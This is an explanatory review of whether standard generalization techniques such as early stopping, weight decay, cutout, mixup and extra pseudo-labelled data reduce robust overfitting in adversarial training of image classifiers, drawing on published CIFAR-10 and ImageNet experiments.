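# Can standard generalization techniques close the robust generalization gap in adversarial training?

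## Adversarial training and two ways to measure overfitting

Adversarial training teaches a classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into categories, to give the right answer even when someone has deliberately altered the input to make it fail. During training, an attack algorithm changes each image slightly to increase the network's error as much as possible, and the network learns from the changed image. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still describe it as the most effective defence against such attacks. However, an adversarially trained network classifies attacked training images much more accurately than attacked new ones, and if training runs long enough, its accuracy on attacked new images often starts to fall. The question is whether the standard remedies for overfitting in ordinary deep learning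 also work here: weight decay, which penalizes large weights; dropout, which switches off random units during training; averaging the weights over the course of training; data augmentation, which alters the training images at random; and more data.

An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but that the network gets wrong. The standard illustration, reprinted in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), is a photograph of a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after the change. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made that picture in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) by shifting pixel values by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

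Their explanation starts from a linear model. Suppose the model multiplies an input of n numbers by n weights whose average size is m. If an attacker changes each number by ε and matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, the output changes by εmn, so even a small ε can have a large effect on an image with many pixels. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial digits, and networks trained with random noise did about as badly (86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise). Adversarial training reduced the error to 17.9%. They also reported that dropout, pretraining and model averaging alone do little to make a network less vulnerable. That finding doesn't show what effect these techniques have when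 combined with adversarial training.

### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by a chosen norm. An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to any single value, while an ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Most experiments on this subject use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes (50,000 for training, 10,000 for testing), with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower every value by at most 8.

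Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its usual mathematical form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss, which is large when the network is wrong. In the inner maximization, the attacker finds the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most. In the outer minimization, the trainer chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. The expectation is over the whole distribution of images, 𝒟, which is unknown, so in practice the trainer minimizes the sum over a finite training set. This makes overfitting possible, since the worst-case loss can shrink on the training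 images without shrinking on other images.

The inner problem has no exact solution that one could compute for a deep network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it. PGD starts from a random perturbation within the budget and repeats one step:

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \operatorname{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]} \Big( \delta^{(t)} + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign} \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta^{(t)}, y) \Big)$$

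For every colour value, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient and moves each value by the full step size α. If a value is then more than ε from its original, clipping brings it back to that limit, which is the "projection" in the name. Take ε = 8 and α = 2, in units of 1/255. A value that is 7 above its original and has a positive gradient moves to +9, and clipping returns it to +8. A value at −3 with a positive gradient moves to −1 and needs no clipping. A further clip keeps the image itself between 0 and 255. PGD-10 takes ten of these steps, and then the trainer updates the weights once on the perturbed images. The ten extra gradient computations per update make the method slow.

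To test whether PGD, an approximate attack, is good enough to train on, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. They found many separate maxima with similar loss values, and therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The conjecture has held up fairly well for networks trained with PGD, though stronger attacks find some adversarial examples that PGD misses.

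Two variants of adversarial training come up repeatedly. One is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. It trains on the clean image and adds a penalty when the network's prediction changes under attack. The trainer can adjust the penalty's weight to trade accuracy on clean images for robustness. In the multi-class version given in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions, which measures how far apart the two probability distributions are. TRADES is based on splitting robust error exactly into two parts: images the network gets wrong even without an attack, and images it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary.

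Single-step training replaces the PGD loop with one step, in the simplest form x + ε·sign(∇L), the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. It takes much less compute, but Mądry and colleagues found that at large perturbation budgets a network can fit the narrow set of examples that a single step produces and still have no resistance to PGD. Catastrophic overfitting is the sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks during single-step training.

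Robust overfitting differs from catastrophic overfitting. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on the test set falls while robust accuracy on the training set keeps rising under the same attack. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, give a practical way to distinguish the two. A stronger attack on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting, but no measurement on those images under the training attack reveals robust overfitting. In their single-step runs, a step size of 10/255 eventually led to catastrophic overfitting. A step size of 7/255 avoided it, but robust overfitting still occurred.

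### Testing robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under a specified attack. It is an upper bound on the network's true robustness, because the attack can miss harmful perturbations.

PGD sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to a network's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute such failures to its fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy. When a network assigns a probability close to 1 to the correct class, the gradient of cross-entropy nearly vanishes, and computer arithmetic may round it to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all the network's outputs by a large constant can cause this without changing any classification, so a network may look robust merely because its outputs are large.

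Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that doesn't change when the model's outputs are rescaled. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. Square Attack uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. On one published CIFAR-10 defence, robust accuracy was 79.67% under the cross-entropy attack alone and 40.22% under all four.

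Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components and measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. The drops were much smaller for plain adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, and that of Rice and colleagues from 58% to 53.42%. For such models, PGD overstates robustness by a few points, which is tolerable for tracking a single network through training but less so for ranking competing methods.

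AutoAttack has since become the default benchmark, according to Luo and colleagues. But it takes a lot of compute, and plotting robust accuracy over training means rerunning the attack at every point. Partly for this reason, Kim, Park and colleagues used PGD-10 in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, for which they trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10. Much of the evidence on overfitting therefore comes from PGD attacks.

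A robust accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the attack, architecture and budget. The same network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against the single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Rice and colleagues found that the robust error of two models was 0.9 points higher with their implementation of PGD than with the one published with TRADES. In their experiments, a Wide ResNet, a broader version of a common image network, also had a robust error about 3.5 points lower than the smaller ResNet-18 trained with the same method. Any model scores higher with a smaller budget. Under AutoAttack, one randomized defence had a robust accuracy of 9.92% at 8/255 and 47.97% at 4/255. A technique that appears to gain three points over a result in another paper may therefore have gained nothing, so the comparisons worth trusting are those in which the same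 researchers changed only one thing.

### The gap and the drop

Write A(t) for robust accuracy after epoch t, an epoch being one pass through the training set, and let T be the last epoch. The two measures of overfitting are then

$$\text{robust generalization gap} = A_{\text{train}}(T) - A_{\text{test}}(T)$$

$$\text{best-to-final drop} = \max_{t \le T} A_{\text{test}}(t) - A_{\text{test}}(T)$$

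with the same attack throughout. Kim and colleagues define the gap through errors instead of accuracies, which gives the same number. Rice and colleagues use the drop as their measure of robust overfitting, and average the final figure over the last five epochs because robust accuracy jumps about from one epoch to the next. Some caution is still in order. The best of many noisy readings is always somewhat lucky, so a small drop can appear where there is no downward trend.

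The gap is the difference between robust training accuracy and robust test accuracy at a given epoch, while the drop is the fall in robust test accuracy from the best epoch to the last. Between those two epochs, the gap widens by the rise in robust training accuracy plus the drop. The gap can therefore grow a lot without any drop, if training accuracy rises while test accuracy stays level.

The three models and their figures are invented to illustrate how far the measures can differ. Accuracies are in per cent, and the gap and the drop are in percentage points.

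| Invented model | Final robust training accuracy | Best robust test accuracy | Final robust test accuracy | Gap | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 60 | 51 | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| Overfitted | 90 | 53 | 45 | 45 | 8 |
| Over-regularized | 31 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 0 |

The over-regularized model has the smallest gap and no drop, but it is the least robust of the three by a wide margin. Its training and test accuracy are close because it has learned little about either set. The overfitted model has the largest gap and the largest drop, but its weights from the best epoch give the most robust network in the table. At the last epoch, the moderate model is the most robust.

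Real networks behave like the over-regularized one often enough to matter. When Rice and colleagues made weight penalties large enough, the training and test curves coincided, but robust test error was worse. In an extreme case, Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, and the networks learned to predict one fixed class for every input. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally common, such a network would score 10% on both the training and test sets under any attack, so its gap would be zero. Among the models of Kim and colleagues, the gap ranged from 0 to 70 points. Some reached 100% robust accuracy on the training set, but none exceeded 65% on the test set. However, their collection includes networks trained without any attack, and a network that fails on every perturbed image also has no gap.

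"Closing the gap" can therefore mean removing the drop, so that the last epoch is as good as the best one. It can also mean shrinking the difference between training and test robustness, or raising the best robust test accuracy a network reaches during training, which matters most to someone deploying it. A technique may succeed in one sense and fail in another. Saving the best weights instead of the last removes nearly all of the drop by construction but doesn't raise the best accuracy. A heavy penalty on the weights can shrink the gap between training and test robustness by lowering training accuracy. More useful data might raise test accuracy throughout training and still leave a drop at the end.

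The drop itself is surprising. Deep networks trained on clean images can often reach zero training error, effectively memorizing the training set, and their performance on test images typically keeps improving afterward. Practitioners have therefore learned to use large networks and train them for as long as they can, and the best saved version tends to be the last or close to it. In adversarial training, the same practice reduces robustness. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment of Rice and colleagues, robust test error was about eight percentage points higher at the end of training than at its lowest.

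## Robust overfitting, early stopping and the first test of the usual remedies

The eight-point rise comes from a replication of the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues. Rice and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet for 200 epochs against PGD-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They started the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, at 0.1 and divided it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Such reductions are routine because large steps make fast progress early on and smaller ones let the network settle. Training looked normal up to the first reduction. Robust test error then dropped sharply and soon reached its minimum of 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though robust training error kept falling.

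Rice, Wong and Kolter also published their code and training logs in 2020, in a repository named *robust overfitting*. One log covers 110 epochs of training for a smaller network, a ResNet-18, with the learning rate cut tenfold once, after the first 60 epochs. Accuracies are in per cent, and epoch numbers start at 0.

| Epoch | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Gap | Clean test accuracy | Robust test loss |
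|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 (last before the reduction) | 46.0 | 47.2 | −1.2 | 73.4 | 1.41 |
| 60 (first after it) | 52.3 | 51.7 | 0.6 | 79.8 | 1.27 |
| 64 (best) | 56.3 | 52.6 | 3.7 | 81.1 | 1.25 |
| 109 (last) | 63.9 | 48.1 | 15.8 | 83.3 | 1.50 |

One epoch of smaller steps added 4.5 points of robust test accuracy, and the following 49 epochs took most of that away again. The robust test loss ended higher than it had been before the reduction, even though accuracy was slightly better, so the network's mistakes on attacked images must have become more confident. Clean test accuracy kept improving. Someone who watched only that column would have had no reason to stop. (The gap is negative at first because the code tallies training accuracy during each epoch, while the weights are still changing. The other gaps are probably a little too small for the same reason.)

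### Other datasets and training methods

Rice and colleagues repeated the experiment on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers; on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes; and on ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes. The table gives robust test error in per cent. The CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ figures are for a Wide ResNet, the ImageNet figures for a ResNet-50 and the rest for a ResNet-18.

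| Dataset | Budget | Best | Final | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, value unclear | 63.0 | 94.8 | 31.8 |

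Robust test error rose in every case, though on SVHN under the ℓ2 attack it rose by little more than a point. The two ImageNet rows have the largest increases and are the least reliable. For these, Rice and colleagues continued training robust models that other researchers had released. The ℓ∞ model began at 66.4% robust error, improved to 62.7% and then deteriorated, with a standard deviation of almost nine points over the last five epochs. Its clean error also rose, from 37.0% to 50.5%, whereas on CIFAR-10 clean error fell slightly over the same stretch of training. Some general instability may therefore have added to the robust overfitting. The ImageNet ℓ2 budget is 76/255 in the paper's table, 128/255 in its text and 3 in its appendix. The folder name in the repository matches the appendix.

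Robust overfitting can begin without a sudden reduction in the learning rate. On SVHN, robust test error started to rise before any reduction, after only nine epochs in the ℓ2 run. The SVHN runs started at a learning rate of 0.01, which the CIFAR-10 runs reached only after their first reduction. Rice and colleagues infer that overfitting sets in once the learning rate is below some threshold, and that the SVHN runs were below it from the start.

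Robust overfitting also occurs with methods other than PGD training. On CIFAR-10, robust error rose from 53.7% at its best to 59.8% at the end of training for a network trained with a single-step attack, and from 45.0% to 50.6% for one trained with TRADES.

### Learning rates, network width and very long training

If the trouble starts when the learning rate falls, a gentler fall might avoid it. Rice and colleagues tried four alternatives on a ResNet-18:

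- lowering the rate by 0.01 every 50 epochs, over 500 epochs in all;
- lowering it in a straight line from 0.1 to 0.01 between epochs 100 and 150;
- lowering it along a cosine curve from 0.1 to 0 over 200 epochs;
- a cyclic schedule, in which the rate climbs from 0 to 0.2 over the first two-fifths of training and then returns to 0.

The smoother learning rate schedules gave smoother curves, but robust overfitting still occurred, and none reached a best error as low as the abrupt schedule's. The cyclic schedule came closest to avoiding robust overfitting, since its best epoch was near the end of training. Extending it to 300 epochs made both the best and the final error worse.

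A short cyclic schedule worked well for single-step training. After 50 epochs, the final weights had a robust error of 53.2%, about the same as the best weights of the 200-epoch run. But the network was undertrained with too few epochs and overfitted with too many, so choosing the number of epochs served the same purpose as early stopping.

They also tuned the abrupt schedule. Reducing the learning rate earlier, at epoch 60, 70, 80 or 90, gave best errors between 46.9% and 47.4%, no better than the 46.7% at epoch 100. Raising the starting rate to 0.5 increased the best error to 51.0%. Only a slightly larger reduction, to 0.006 instead of 0.01, helped, lowering the best error to 46.0%. All of these runs later overfit.

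Network size was the next possible cause of robust overfitting. According to classical statistics, test error falls and then rises as a model gets more parameters. In deep learning, it often falls again once the model is large enough. This pattern, called double descent, is a common justification for using networks with far more parameters than training images. Longer training, like greater size, lets a network fit its training set more closely, but robust overfitting suggests that the two affect test error differently.

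To separate double descent from robust overfitting, Rice and colleagues trained Wide ResNets with width factors from 1 to 20, the width factor being a multiplier for the number of channels in each layer. Final robust test error followed a double-descent curve. Beyond a factor of 5 it kept falling as the networks got wider, even though a network of that width was still far from classifying every attacked training image correctly. Doubling the factor from 10 to 20 lowered the best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final error from 51.4% to 48.8%. But at every width, robust error was higher at the end of training than at its best, and at a factor of 20 the gap was still 7.0 points. The widest network at the end of training was less robust than the network half its width had been at its best. Rice and colleagues concluded that double descent and robust overfitting are separate phenomena,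 since widening the network lowers robust error while training for more epochs raises it at any width.

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, dispute the second half of that conclusion. They kept the learning rate fixed and trained for far longer than usual. In a Wide ResNet with a width factor of 5, robust test error fell, rose, and began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. In a medium-sized network it fell and then rose without recovering, and in a small one it only fell. Ordinary networks behave the same way when many of their training labels are wrong, so Dong and colleagues interpret robust overfitting as the early part of a double descent over training time.

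This weakens the claim that the two phenomena are unrelated, but it matters less to someone training a network. Dong and colleagues report that the error comes down again, but they don't report that it falls below its first minimum. A thousand epochs of PGD training also take five times as much computation as the 200 that Rice and colleagues used. In a training run of normal length, the best place to stop is the first minimum.

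### How early stopping works

Early stopping is an old technique that deep learning had largely abandoned. In adversarial training it works as follows.

1. Set aside some of the training images as a validation set and never update the weights on them. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.
2. After each epoch, attack the validation images with PGD and record the network's robust accuracy on them.
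3. If that accuracy is higher than after any earlier epoch, save the weights in place of the previously saved ones.
4. At the end, use the saved weights and discard the last ones.

Their code runs training to the end, so "stopping" means choosing among checkpoints, the saved copies of the weights. Ending training once validation accuracy has clearly begun to fall can save compute.

Early stopping needs a validation set because choosing the checkpoint with the best test accuracy uses the test images to make a decision, which makes the reported accuracy somewhat too high. On a ResNet-18, the checkpoint that Rice and colleagues chose with the validation images had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint by test error. This 0.2-point difference is reassuringly small given that the validation set had only 1,000 images. Robust accuracy on that many images has a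 standard error of about 1.6 points, but the rise in error after the best epoch is several times that, and the validation curve tracked the test curve closely. Validation also adds little compute. In the log above, an epoch of training took about 278 seconds and the attack on 10,000 test images about 52, so attacking 1,000 validation images would take around five seconds.

Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent advantage of TRADES over PGD training. Zhang and colleagues had reported a robust error of 43.4% for TRADES, which researchers took as a substantial advance. Their schedule reduced the learning rate at epochs 75 and 90 of 100, but their released code stopped at epoch 76, one epoch after the first reduction. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to convergence, its best checkpoint had a robust error of 44.1% and its last one 50.6%. The best checkpoint from ordinary PGD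 training, with the same Wide ResNet architecture and the same 20-step test attack, had a robust error of 42.3%.

Rice and colleagues extend this claim to virtually all the recent improvements on PGD training. They compare it directly with TRADES, using the same architecture and attack, though the checkpoints for both methods were chosen on the test set. Their evidence on other methods is less direct. Their repository also reports a result from a stricter test. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on published defences in April 2020, early-stopped PGD training ranked fifth on CIFAR-10 and first among methods that used no additional data.

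The drop also appears under AutoAttack. Dong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with PGD and measured 47.35% robust accuracy at the best checkpoint and 41.42% at the last. Clean accuracy, measured on unaltered images, rose from 82.67% to 84.91%. Stopping early therefore gained about six points of robust accuracy but lost about two points of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy was 24.79% at the best checkpoint and 19.75% at the last, with almost no difference in clean accuracy.

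Early stopping avoids the drop in robust test accuracy but leaves whatever gap exists at the chosen checkpoint. In the ResNet-18 log, that gap was 3.7 points, compared with 15.8 at the end of training. The gap was smaller partly because training accuracy was lower. At epoch 64 the network still misclassified 44% of the attacked training images and 47% of the attacked test images, and further training reduced the training error but increased the test error. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found that early stopping in effect selects weights around which the robust loss is flatter, though it still only selects a checkpoint that training had already reached.

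### Weight penalties, augmentation and extra data

A remedy that let the network train to the end without overfitting could in principle do better than early stopping. Rice and colleagues tested five candidates on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and PGD-10 training, trying a range of strengths wherever the strength was adjustable. The table gives errors in per cent for the best setting they found, apart from two disputed values for the ℓ2 penalty.

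| Remedy | Best robust error | Final robust error | Drop | Final clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with validation set | 46.7 | 46.9 | 0.2 | 18.2 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6 | 53.0 | 4.4 | 15.9 |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4 | 55.2 or 51.4 | 8.8 or 5.0 | 15.7 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 | 2.1 | 16.8 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 | 2.8 | 23.3 |
| Pseudo-labelled data | 40.2 | 47.1 | 6.9 | 23.0 |

For early stopping, "final" refers to the checkpoint selected using the validation set. For the other methods, it refers to an average over the last five epochs.

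The first two remedies add a term λΩ(θ) to the adversarial training loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the ℓ1 penalty, Ω is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which tends to push many of them to exactly zero. For the ℓ2 penalty, better known as weight decay, Ω is the sum of their squares. Rice and colleagues tried four values of λ for the ℓ1 penalty, each ten times the last. The networks overfitted with the two smaller values and were over-regularized with the two larger ones. The best value, 5·10⁻⁵, still gave a final error six points higher than early stopping did.

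The ℓ2 results follow the same pattern, but the exact figures are in doubt. Both the preprint and the published version print the drop as 55.2, which repeats the final error. Subtraction gives 8.8. The preprint's appendix lists a drop of 8.8, but beside a final error of 51.4%, which would imply a drop of 5.0. The text calls ℓ2 the best of the explicit penalties and, in the same sentence, gives its final error as 55.2%. Since ℓ1 finished at 53.0%, that claim is true only if the lower figure is right. In both versions, the best coefficient is 5·10⁻³ in a figure caption and 5·10⁻² in the text. Either final error is well above 46.9%, so the penalty still falls short, but the ℓ2 figures are too uncertain to quote to the decimal point.

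The standard recipe in these experiments already included weight decay of 5·10⁻⁴, a common value in deep learning, and robust overfitting occurred anyway. The experiments therefore tested whether stronger weight decay would stop it. Later researchers tried other weight decay settings and got more varied results.

Cutout blanks out a random square of each training image so the network can't rely on any single part. Rice and colleagues varied the side of the square from 2 to 20 pixels. The best length was 14, which covers about a fifth of a CIFAR-10 image. Larger squares slowed the overfitting, but it occurred at every size. Final robust error was 48.8%, and the best checkpoint only matched early stopping without cutout.

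Mixup blends two training images and their labels. From images x₁ and x₂ with labels y₁ and y₂ it makes

$$\tilde{x} = w\,x_1 + (1-w)\,x_2, \qquad \tilde{L} = w\,L(\theta, \tilde{x}+\delta, y_1) + (1-w)\,L(\theta, \tilde{x}+\delta, y_2)$$

where w is a random number between 0 and 1. PGD then looks for the δ that makes the blended loss as large as possible. A parameter α controls the blending, and higher values make even mixtures more common. Rice and colleagues tried values from 0.2 to 2.0 and found 1.4 to be the best.

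The table somewhat overstates robust overfitting with mixup. The learning curve was noisy but sloped steadily downward, and much of the 2.8-point drop may come from comparing an epoch that did well by chance with an average. Mixup largely stopped the overfitting, but its final robust error was still 49.1%, two points worse than early stopping, and its clean error was five points worse.

At low strength, each of these remedies let the network fit the attacked training images closely and overfit. Making a remedy strong enough to prevent that also kept the network from learning what would have carried over to new images. To help, a remedy would have to limit overfitting more than useful learning at some strength in between, but in these runs no intermediate strength gave a better final result than early stopping. Combining a remedy with early stopping hardly helped either. The best checkpoints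 with ℓ2, cutout and mixup had robust errors between 46.3% and 46.7%, against 46.7% without them. Differences that small are within the sampling error for 10,000 test images.

The exception was pseudo-labelled data, which consists of unlabelled images that an ordinary classifier has labelled. Rice and colleagues used 500,000 such images from the TinyImages collection and filled half of every training batch with them. The best checkpoint had a robust error of 40.2%, 6.5 points lower than the best without extra data. This was a larger gain than they got from replacing the ResNet-18 with a Wide ResNet. Carmon and colleagues had earlier reached 38.5% by using a Wide ResNet with the same kind of extra data.

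At the end of training, robust test error averaged 47.1%, no better than early stopping on the original data and 6.9 points worse than the best checkpoint's 40.2%. The smoothed learning curve was fairly flat, which suggests that this gap came mainly from fluctuation between epochs rather than severe robust overfitting. Even after training error had settled, robust test error varied over a range of almost ten points, so the choice of checkpoint still mattered a great deal. Sampling error on 10,000 images is about half a point, so most of that variation reflects real differences between the saved networks, and it should be possible to pick a good one using a validation set. But Rice and colleagues chose the 40.2% checkpoint by its test error, so that figure is slightly optimistic.

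They concluded that no remedy used alone improves significantly on early stopping. They trained more than 75 models, and the conclusion is well supported for the settings they tried. However, they tested the remedies only one at a time, on one dataset, with one small architecture and one learning-rate schedule. The ± values in their table show variation between the last epochs of a run, not between repeated runs. Later work on data augmentation overturned part of their conclusion.

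They did not test dropout as a remedy. They describe it in their review of related work as a common way to reduce overfitting, but the table has no row for it. Their Wide ResNet code includes a dropout layer, but the released SVHN script sets its rate to zero.

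## Weight decay and dropout

Rice and colleagues tested only ℓ2 penalties at or above the usual weight decay of 5·10⁻⁴. But many earlier papers on adversarial training had used weaker values, and the choice of weight decay affected robustness more than some of the methods those papers proposed.

### How weight decay works

Weight decay adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the training loss, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of the vector of all the network's weights. The gradient of this penalty is λw, so one step of gradient descent becomes

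$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t) - \eta\lambda\,w_t = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t)$$

Here η is the learning rate and L is the loss on images that PGD has perturbed. The penalty doesn't depend on the image, so it doesn't affect how PGD perturbs the image. Each training step shrinks all the weights by the same small proportion and then adjusts them to reduce the adversarial loss.

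With η = 0.1 and λ = 5·10⁻⁴, weight decay multiplies each weight by 0.99995 at every step. CIFAR-10 takes 391 steps per epoch at the usual batch size of 128, so a weight that received no gradient would lose about 2% of its value per epoch, or 0.4% at λ = 10⁻⁴. Most training runs use momentum, which carries part of each step into the next and makes weights shrink roughly ten times faster. A weight can therefore stay large only if the training images keep producing gradients that restore it. A pattern shared by many images produces such gradients in nearly every batch, while a peculiarity of one image produces them only once per epoch.

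In a linear model, smaller weights limit how far an attack can change the output. But most deep networks use batch normalization, which rescales each layer's outputs to a standard range and so cancels much of the effect of shrinking that layer's weights. How much weight decay helps in these networks therefore has to be measured by experiment.

### Small changes in the coefficient

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, compared the settings of 21 published methods for CIFAR-10. Four used a weight decay of 10⁻⁴, nine used 2·10⁻⁴ and eight used 5·10⁻⁴. 2·10⁻⁴ probably became common because Mądry and colleagues had used it. Pang and colleagues then trained Wide ResNets with PGD for 110 epochs, changing only the weight decay. The table gives accuracies in per cent at the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy. WRN-34-10 is a Wide ResNet with 34 layers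 and a width factor of 10, and WRN-34-20 is twice as wide.

| Network | Weight decay | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 1·10⁻⁴ | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| WRN-34-10 | 2·10⁻⁴ | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| WRN-34-10 | 5·10⁻⁴ | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| WRN-34-20 | 1·10⁻⁴ | 86.21 | 49.74 | 47.58 |
| WRN-34-20 | 2·10⁻⁴ | 86.73 | 51.39 | 49.03 |
| WRN-34-20 | 5·10⁻⁴ | 86.97 | 57.57 | 53.26 |

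On the narrower network, raising the weight decay coefficient from 10⁻⁴ to 5·10⁻⁴ increased robust accuracy by 7.2 points under PGD-10 and 5.8 under AutoAttack. Doubling the width at 5·10⁻⁴ added only about one point under either attack. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so tuning weight decay on unperturbed images would have given almost no reason to prefer one value over another.

These are best-checkpoint figures, so the gain isn't just a smaller drop at the end of training. Weight decay did affect overfitting, however. Networks with weaker decay learned faster at first, but their robust test accuracy began to fall earlier. The comparison may have been unfair to them, because the learning rate stayed at 0.1 until epoch 100, and they began to overfit before the reduction that normally produces the best checkpoint. Pang and colleagues therefore tried reducing the learning rate before overfitting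 began, and a weight decay of 5·10⁻⁴ still gave the best robustness. In cross-sections of the decision boundary, it also left more distance between the images and the regions where the network misclassified them.

Stronger weight decay also helped other kinds of adversarial training. For TRADES, raising it from 2·10⁻⁴ to 5·10⁻⁴ increased AutoAttack accuracy by 2.0 to 3.8 points, depending on network width and other settings. The same change added 1.1 points in a 15-epoch single-step run and 1.4 points in a short run of "free" adversarial training, which saves time by reusing gradient computations. These runs may have gained less because they were short and left less time for overfitting.

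These results also complicate the earlier comparison between TRADES and early-stopped PGD training. Zhang and colleagues released TRADES with a weight decay of 2·10⁻⁴, while Rice and colleagues used 5·10⁻⁴ for PGD training. Pang and colleagues tested both methods at both weight decays on WRN-34-10 with a budget of 8/255. The figures are AutoAttack accuracies in per cent.

| Weight decay | PGD training | TRADES |
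|---|---|---|
| 2·10⁻⁴ | 48.72 | 50.94 |
| 5·10⁻⁴ | 52.19 | 53.83 |

At equal weight decay, TRADES had about two points higher robust accuracy than PGD training, but about two points lower clean accuracy. However, PGD training with the larger weight decay coefficient beat TRADES with the smaller one. Some of PGD training's apparent advantage over TRADES may therefore have come from weight decay, in addition to early stopping.

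No single weight decay coefficient suits every network. When Pang and colleagues replaced the usual activation function, ReLU, with some alternatives, such as ELU and tanh, a weight decay of 5·10⁻⁴ made the results much worse, and they had to use 5·10⁻⁵. Their experiments also cover only CIFAR-10, and they warn that the conclusions may not hold on other datasets. In the experiments of Rice and colleagues, the standard value of 5·10⁻⁴ already reduced overfitting considerably, and they measured the overfitting that remained.

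### Adaptive weight decay

With a fixed weight decay coefficient λ, the balance between the penalty and the adversarial loss can still change during training. The ratio of their contributions to each update is λ‖w‖/‖∇L‖, which depends on the norms of the weights and the gradient. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022) argue in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* that this makes any fixed value of λ a poor compromise.

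In one experiment, a WRN-28-10 was trained on CIFAR-10 with seven-step PGD, using 17 fixed weight decay coefficients from 5·10⁻⁵ to 5·10⁻³. With small coefficients, the loss gradient dominated the decay term, the weights stayed large, and robust accuracy on held-out images stopped improving or fell late in training. Large coefficients eliminated this overfitting, but the network then fitted even the training images poorly. The best coefficient, 8.9·10⁻⁴, still allowed some overfitting, which was clearer in the robust loss than in robust accuracy.

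Their remedy holds the ratio constant and lets the coefficient vary. At each step t, they compute

$$\lambda_t = \lambda_{\text{awd}}\,\frac{\|\nabla L(w_t)\|}{\|w_t\|}$$

where λ_awd is the chosen ratio. To steady it, they take a running average made up of 90% of the new value and 10% of the previous average. They treat the result as a constant when updating the weights, so the method needs no second derivatives and adds almost no computation.

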